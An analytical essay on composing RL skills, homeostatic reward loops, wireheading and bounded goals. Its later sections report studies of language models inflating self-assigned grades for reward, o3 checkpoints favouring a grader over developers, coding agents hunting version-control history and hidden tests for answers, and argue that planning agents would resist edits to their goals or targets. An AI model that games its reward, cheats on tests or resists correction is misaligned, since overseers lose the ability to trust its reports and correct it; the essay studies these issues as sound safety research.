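Todorov's arm model used a table of about 20 million states. In *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018) combined skills learned by neural networks. They trained each network to earn reward while keeping its actions as varied as possible. This variety makes the skills easier to combine. For example, if an arm has learned to push a cylinder to any point along a certain line, a second skill can determine which point.

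Their method averages the learned values of each action under the two skills. Each value is calculated as if its own skill will control what happens next, so the average can be too high. Suppose one skill gets a reward of 10 from a left exit and 0 from a right exit, and the other gets the reverse. The junction is worth 10 under each skill, so the average is 10, but either exit gives an average reward of only 5. Haarnoja and colleagues proved a limit on the resulting loss, which shrinks as the two policies become more alike.

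In a simulation, they combined a skill for pushing the cylinder to a horizontal position with one for pushing it to a vertical position. The table gives the average distance from the target, with neighbouring targets 1 unit apart.

| Target | Network trained on the target itself | Two skills combined |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Bottom middle | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Bottom right | 0.18 | 0.15 |

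The results varied too much between runs to show that combining skills was better, but it was clearly no worse. With another learning method, whose policies could represent only one preferred action at a time, the combined skills missed the bottom-right target by 0.43.

The researchers also trained a real robot arm to stack Lego blocks and, separately, to avoid an obstacle. They then put the obstacle in the way and ran each policy ten times. The avoidance policy never stacked the blocks. The stacking policy hit the obstacle every time and stacked the blocks in three runs, while the combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks in all ten.

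This is good evidence that separately learned skills can work together on a physical task. But the researchers had to briefly train a new policy network on the averaged values, so this is not quite the control the essay describes. Although the training needed no new experience and took almost no time compared with learning from scratch, a control loop that adjusts its weights every few seconds would need a faster method.

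### Combining goals with and, or and not

*A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) removed the extra training for tasks in which an agent has to reach one of several goals. An ordinary value function is not enough because it mainly reflects the nearest goal, so an agent may have learned nothing about how to reach a distant goal that two tasks share. The paper's agent instead learns a value for every combination of situation, action and goal, with a large penalty for ending at the wrong goal.

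The agent can then combine tasks. For "task 1 or task 2", it takes the higher of the two values for each goal. For "task 1 and task 2", it takes the lower. For "not task 1", it adds the values from a task where every goal is good to those from a task where every goal is bad, then subtracts the values for task 1. In a grid with four rooms, an agent that has learned "reach a top room" and "reach a left room" can immediately go to the top-right room by combining "top" with "not left". Together with the tasks where every goal is good or every goal is bad, these two skills cover all 16 possible sets of rooms. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also used the method in a video game, where an agent learned to collect certain objects and then followed new combined instructions without further training.

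The proof assumes that actions have predictable results and that tasks differ only in which goals are good. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, showed that under these conditions the agent needs to learn only two tasks, however many goals there are: one where every goal is good and one where every goal is bad. For any new task, it uses the values from the first task for the good goals and the values from the second for the rest. This works because the agent has already learned how to reach every goal, so the new task only needs to specify which ones are good. In the paper's experiments, which included visual tasks and continuous control, learning more tasks did not improve performance.

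This can fail when outcomes are random. Suppose a short path leads at random to either a bakery or a soup shop, and a second path leads to the bakery 80% of the time and otherwise nowhere. Someone who would be happy with either shop should take the short path, which always works. But its value is 0.5 for the bakery and 0.5 for the soup shop, so an agent that takes the higher value for each goal will prefer the second path at 0.8. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof proved that, in the worst case, every set of goals can need its own policy, which means more than a million policies for 20 goals. Tests with random transitions in the original paper still found near-optimal behaviour, so the worst case need not be typical.

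*Skill Machines* (2022) extends the method to tasks with several stages. A skill machine is a set of stages, each with its own combination of goals, and the agent moves to the next stage when it has met the current conditions. An engineer could specify "fetch the parcel, then go to the office, and never enter the kitchen", and the agent could follow the instruction with little or no further learning. A skill machine is a kind of value program, but each goal is either on or off, so it lacks the gradual weighting that hunger and thirst seem to need.

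### Are deep networks nearly linear?

Millidge thought these methods might work because deep networks are "secretly almost linear", so that a policy is close to a weighted sum of a network's internal features. In support, he cited findings that some RL-trained networks had learned a linear world model. The best-known result of this kind in early 2023 came from Othello-GPT, which learned the board game Othello by predicting the next move in game records. Othello-GPT wasn't trained with RL, so the result is weak evidence about networks trained on reward.

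Even a perfectly linear world model would not be enough. Suppose we can read the positions of two switches directly from a network's internal features, and the agent gets a reward only when exactly one switch is on. No weighted sum of the two positions gives the right value. Todorov's problems are linear in a different sense, since his equation is linear in z, but z can depend on the situation in any way.

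The successes above can be explained without assuming a nearly linear network. Haarnoja and colleagues' guarantee depends on how much the policies overlap, and the Boolean method works because the agent has learned a value for every goal. The experiments on combining skills are therefore weak evidence for Millidge's conjecture, though it could still be true. He also suggested deliberately training networks to be more linear.

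### New rewards at run time

Researchers now call agents "zero-shot RL" agents if they can pursue a new reward without further training. One of the main approaches, successor features, is closely related to reward bases. The agent learns how much of each feature, such as distance travelled or energy used, it can expect in the future. A new reward is a set of weights on those features, and the agent multiplies its stored predictions by the weights to get new values. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof recount that later versions also take a description of the goal as an input, so one network can cover a continuous range of goals.

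Successor features can also reduce the problem of relying on values from an old policy. The agent stores predictions for several policies and, at each step, takes the action that scores highest under any of them. If one of those policies always picked the 10 at the second junction, going left would now score 10, so the agent would go left. This works only if the agent has already learned a policy that is good enough for the new goal.

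Behavioural foundation models extend this idea by learning both the features and a large family of policies. The agent learns them by exploring or by studying recorded behaviour, without being told what to achieve. An engineer can then supply a reward function and get a matching policy straight away. This is close to what Millidge wanted in 2023, and nobody has to list the kinds of reward by hand. But if the features do not capture something, such as whether a reply is polite, the agent cannot pursue it without more training.

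## Whether such loops prevent wireheading and other reward-seeking

Wireheading means obtaining reward by acting on the reward signal itself instead of doing what the signal was meant to encourage. The name comes from experiments in the 1950s in which James Olds and Peter Milner let rats press a lever to send current through an electrode in their brains. Millidge mentions wireheading only in a footnote to the 2023 essay that explains why he called animals "almost entirely" corrigible.

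Millidge claims that hedonic loops are one of the main mechanisms that keep the brain from wireheading, with "surprising but partial success". He also claims that many people would probably remove their loops if they could, to have pleasure without building up tolerance. Tolerance protects against wireheading because, if a repeated pleasure is worth less each time, someone who finds a shortcut to it soon has little reason to keep using it. Millidge cites no experiment for either claim.

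Millidge gives bulimia and severe depression as exceptions. People with bulimia eat, which relieves some of their hunger, and then vomit before they absorb most of the calories. (Millidge attributes the relief to a release of ghrelin, but ghrelin promotes hunger and normally falls after a meal.) In severe depression, mood fails to return from extreme sadness to its usual level. He also says that people rarely fight their drives, and that those who do usually tamper with the loop instead of the underlying goal. He counts this in favour of corrigibility, but it is also evidence against loops preventing wireheading, because feeding a loop false signals is very close to wireheading.

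### A drug never taken

Tolerance cannot explain why most people have never taken cocaine, because it develops only with use. Steven Byrnes, who wrote the comparison of salt experiments discussed earlier, offers another explanation in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. He describes an agent that predicts what its plans will lead to and scores those predictions with a learned value function. Experiencing a reward changes the value function, but merely knowing about the reward does not. Elsewhere, Byrnes writes that he has never taken cocaine and feels mostly neutral about the thought of taking it, even though he is sure it would cause very intense feelings. If he tried it, he would learn to want it.

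Suppose an evening with friends gives a man a reward of 3 and a first dose of a drug would give him 10. His learned value for the drug is 0, so he sees his friends, even if he could accurately describe how good the drug would feel. One night somebody talks him into taking it. With a learning rate of 0.5, his learned value for the drug rises to 5, and the next night he chooses it himself. The table shows what happens if every dose gives a reward of 10, and what happens if tolerance reduces the reward by 4 with each dose.

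| Dose | Reward without tolerance | Learned value afterwards | Reward with tolerance | Learned value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 7.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 8.8 | 2 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 10 | 9.4 | −2 | 0.9 |

Without tolerance he never goes back to his friends, but with it he stops after the fourth dose. If the tolerance then wears off and he takes one more dose, the value jumps to 5.4 and he starts again.

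Both explanations can therefore be true. Byrnes's account predicts that people will often decline a drug they have never tried, however good it is, and Millidge's predicts that the drug will lose some of its appeal with use. The accounts differ on someone who has no tolerance loop and has never tried the drug. Byrnes would expect that person to decline, but if loops were the only protection, the person would have no reason to decline. Real tolerance protects less well than the table suggests, because users can take larger doses and may feel ill when they stop.

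Neither protection helped rats with electrodes, because they had already felt the current, and the current did not trigger the loops that make food less rewarding as the stomach fills. Byrnes recounts that a rat may press the lever for 24 hours without stopping to eat, drink or rest, until it collapses.

Byrnes's explanation doesn't strictly need planning, because a model-free learner that has never received a reward from the drug also has no learned reason to take it. Planning allows an agent to foresee the reward and still turn it down.

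Byrnes also explains why an agent might never come to want the reward signal itself. A child learns that candy predicts reward. Years later she learns that certain signals in her brain predict the same reward, but candy already predicts it, so there is no prediction error to make the brain signals more desirable. He calls this "finders keepers". He expects most agents to have at most a weak wireheading drive, meaning they want more reward but will trade it against other things they care about.

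One commenter found this too fragile to rely on. An agent that gets a reward when someone presses a button might learn to value the button, but a slightly smarter agent might notice the wire behind it and value that instead. The commenter suspected that people value real outcomes because of evolution, not learning within a lifetime. Byrnes replied that an agent that values the button would see short-circuiting the wire as destroying the best thing in the world. But he agreed that wireheading is hard to escape once an agent has tried it. That is a serious problem for artificial agents, which often learn by trying things at random. An agent with a one in a thousand chance of trying a shortcut at each step will almost certainly try it within 10,000 steps.

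### Would an agent keep its own loops?

Millidge thought it unclear whether animals would stay corrigible if they could modify themselves freely. The answer depends on how the agent evaluates the change. The animal from the first section has an energy store at 4 and a set-point of 10, and each meal adds 3. With its loop intact, it eats two meals and stops. If it deleted the loop, the weight on food would stay at 6 and it would eat four meals.

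| How the agent scores the future | With the loop | Without the loop | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the reward signal it expects to receive | 6 + 3 = 9 | 4 × 6 = 24 | Delete |
| By its present weight on food | 2 × 6 = 12 | 4 × 6 = 24 | Delete |
| By how much closer its body gets to the set-point | 27 + 9 = 36 | 27 + 9 − 9 − 27 = 0 | Keep |

The middle row is a concern for anyone who wants to build the essay's proposal, because reward bases score the future with present weights. A reward-bases agent has no model of the world, so it would not foresee the benefit of deleting its loop, but a planner that used the same scores could. The planner's choice would also depend on how hungry it was at the time, since on a full stomach its weight on food is 0 and the futures with and without the loop both score 0.

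An agent that keeps its loop because it cares about the set-point may be harder to correct. Byrnes writes that he would not mind if his tastes shifted from chocolate ice cream to strawberry, but would mind very much if his brain gradually made him stop loving his children. He expects a planning agent to sabotage any process that edits its desires, unless it has come to want that process to continue. The same mechanism protects people from untried drugs. An agent that judges every future by its current values will refuse both wireheading and any correction that those values do not favour.

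Human behavior is mixed evidence. Some people would no doubt remove their tolerance to pleasure, as Millidge expects. But many take drugs such as semaglutide to reduce their appetite, which in effect strengthens a loop to serve a longer-term aim.

### Bounded goals and power

Millidge also argued that satisficing goals are safer than maximising ones, because an agent has much less reason to gather power for a goal that is bounded and fairly easy to achieve. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that this need not hold for satisficers under their formal definition. He cited his paper with Prasad Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022).

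A satisficer in that paper picks at random among all the outcomes that are good enough. Suppose an agent that stays switched on can reach outcome A or B, while one that accepts shutdown gets C. The three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and anything above 3 is good enough. In two of the six possible orders, C is worth 0, so the agent always stays on. In the other four, C and one of the other outcomes are good enough, so it stays on half the time. Averaged over all six, it stays on two-thirds of the time. If staying on made 99 outcomes reachable instead of two, the average would be 99%. The agent doesn't value staying on in itself, but most of the outcomes it could settle for require it.

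The result holds for maximisers, satisficers and several other kinds of agent because it depends on how easily a change of goal redirects the agent, a property Turner calls retargetability. Millidge wants something close to this property from a value program, so the theorem raises a difficulty for him beyond the meaning of "satisficing".

Turner did not think his own arguments apply to the real-world behaviour that people describe as satisficing. He introduced the paper in a LessWrong post with the same title, *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, where he called the usual worries about utility maximisation "subtly misguided". The theorem also counts every reshuffling of a goal equally, whereas engineers choose goals deliberately. It undermines the claim that satisficing is safe by definition, but is little evidence of how a particular agent with a well-chosen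 goal would behave.

An agent with a bounded goal can still behave in extreme ways if it tries to make certain that it has met the goal. For example, an agent told to make 100 paperclips could keep building instruments to check that it had made exactly 100. Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, discusses a similar case in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, and proposes that the effort spent on checking should have diminishing returns too. He argues that agents with several homeostatic goals would also be easier to correct, because an agent that has met its targets has little reason to stop people from setting new ones.

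That last step is doubtful. Pihlakas suggests penalising the squared distance from each target. If the current target is 100 paperclips and a manager wants to change it to 200, the agent can predict that the change will leave it 100 paperclips away from its current target, a penalty of 10,000. A planner that scores the future by its current target therefore has a strong reason to resist the change. Pihlakas lists getting agents to accept changing targets among the problems that still need work.

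Even an agent that accepts new targets is only as safe as whoever sets them. A LessWrong reader said that flexible goals help only while someone controls the agent. The reader expected any AI at human level or above to eventually gain autonomy and do whatever it wanted. The reader also considered humans barely aligned on average. Because sociopathy is partly genetic, the reader thought most people probably have a specific social instinct that engineers would need to understand and copy.

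Millidge concedes much of the objection when he replies that people obey hunger more reliably than their moral ideals. He thinks people learn those ideals from culture or extend them from more basic rewards. If morality is weak in people because it has no drive of its own, engineers would have to build a moral drive into the agent, which means specifying in advance what that drive should respond to.

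### Homeostatic tasks for language models

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models can keep a quantity near a target. They ran each task ten times with GPT-4o mini and ten times with Claude 3.5 Haiku, for 100 steps per run. At every step, the model saw the full history of levels, actions and rewards, then chose how much to add to the quantity. The level also drifted at random. The model earned 1 point for each unit it added, but whenever the level was more than 10 units from the target, it lost 10 points for every unit of distance from the target.

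Both models mostly succeeded when they had one quantity to manage, but with two independent quantities they often managed well for a while and then drove one far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini added more and more to the second quantity until, at step 99, it added 325 and the level stood 10,984 above a target of 100, where the penalty was about 110,000 points a step. In another run, the level had drifted too high, and the model correctly waited while it fell from 48 to 31 above target. The model then began adding 5 at a time, and the level finished 131 above target.

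In a related task, the models had to divide up to 10 units per step between two goals with diminishing returns. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave everything to one goal from step 11 onwards and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. Telling the models to balance the goals helped but did not eliminate the problem.

The runaway behaviour lost points, so it was not reward hacking. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that the models were copying their own recent actions, but they do not know why this happened only when there were two goals. They published selected runs without overall failure rates, and both models are now more than two years old. The experiment has no outer loop that adjusts the models' goals, so it does not test Millidge's proposal directly. It shows that a model may not behave in a bounded way even when it is given a description of a bounded goal and told about every penalty.

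### When an agent can fake the reward

Africa and Ting (2025) ran the most direct experiment on wireheading itself, in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news stories in one sentence. In the first condition, an external score set the reward. In the second, the model also graded its own work, but its grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's grade was the reward.

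When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality of the summaries was about 0.05. When an external score set the reward, quality was about 0.20. Llama's self-grades exceeded measured quality by 0.92 when they set the reward and by 0.55 when they did not, so control of the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the gap. Some of the remaining 0.55 may not be overconfidence, because Africa and Ting measured quality by word overlap with a reference summary, which can give a good summary a low score. On arithmetic, Mistral inflated its grades but still got 75% of the answers right.

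Africa and Ting also explain this with a proof. If an inflated grade always earns a reward of 1 and honest work earns at most 0.2, an agent loses at least 0.8 each time it works honestly, no matter how much it discounts future rewards.

A hedonic loop would not remove the incentive to inflate grades. Suppose the agent stops wanting reward once it has collected 50 points. Honest work earns 0.2 points a round, so reaching 50 takes 250 rounds, while inflating grades takes 50. The loop limits how long the agent cheats, but if work takes any effort, cheating is still the easiest way to get enough. Bodies have the same weakness, as bulimia shows, and partly make up for it by measuring food more than once. Taste and a full stomach can end a meal, but if the calories never arrive, falling blood sugar and shrinking fat stores later bring the hunger back. The equivalent for an AI agent would be a second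 measurement that it cannot influence, a kind of sensor that Millidge's 2025 post left as an open question.

Larger models show related behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, studied four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. They trained the models further on invented documents that made them believe the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users or developers, then measured whose preferences the models followed. Apollo Research concludes that RL can increase reward-seeking, and that the resulting models may act against their developers' intentions when they expect a higher reward for it.

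This result complicates Byrnes's explanation, because documents alone changed the models' behaviour before they had received any reward for the new behaviour. But it does not refute the explanation, because the models had already earned reward from graders many times. They were more like a cocaine user who hears of a new dealer than someone who has only read about the drug.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found a similar pattern in coding models. He gave them unseen programming problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still looked for them by searching the project's history for the official fix, inspecting the underlying version-control files or scanning the computer for hidden tests. The attempts were most common on the hardest problems. Gui argues that the models had learned to do this in training environments where answers did leak. If he is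 right, they were repeating behaviour that had been rewarded before, as Byrnes's account predicts. Looking for a leaked answer is reward hacking in the broad sense, but it is not wireheading unless the model interferes with the scoring itself.

Current models vary widely in how often they cheat. The safety company Gray Swan tested agents in 25 scenarios across 11 environments, repeating each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of tests and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. These large differences suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce reward hacking, but we can't tell from the rates alone which methods worked, or whether bounded rewards would reduce cheating further.
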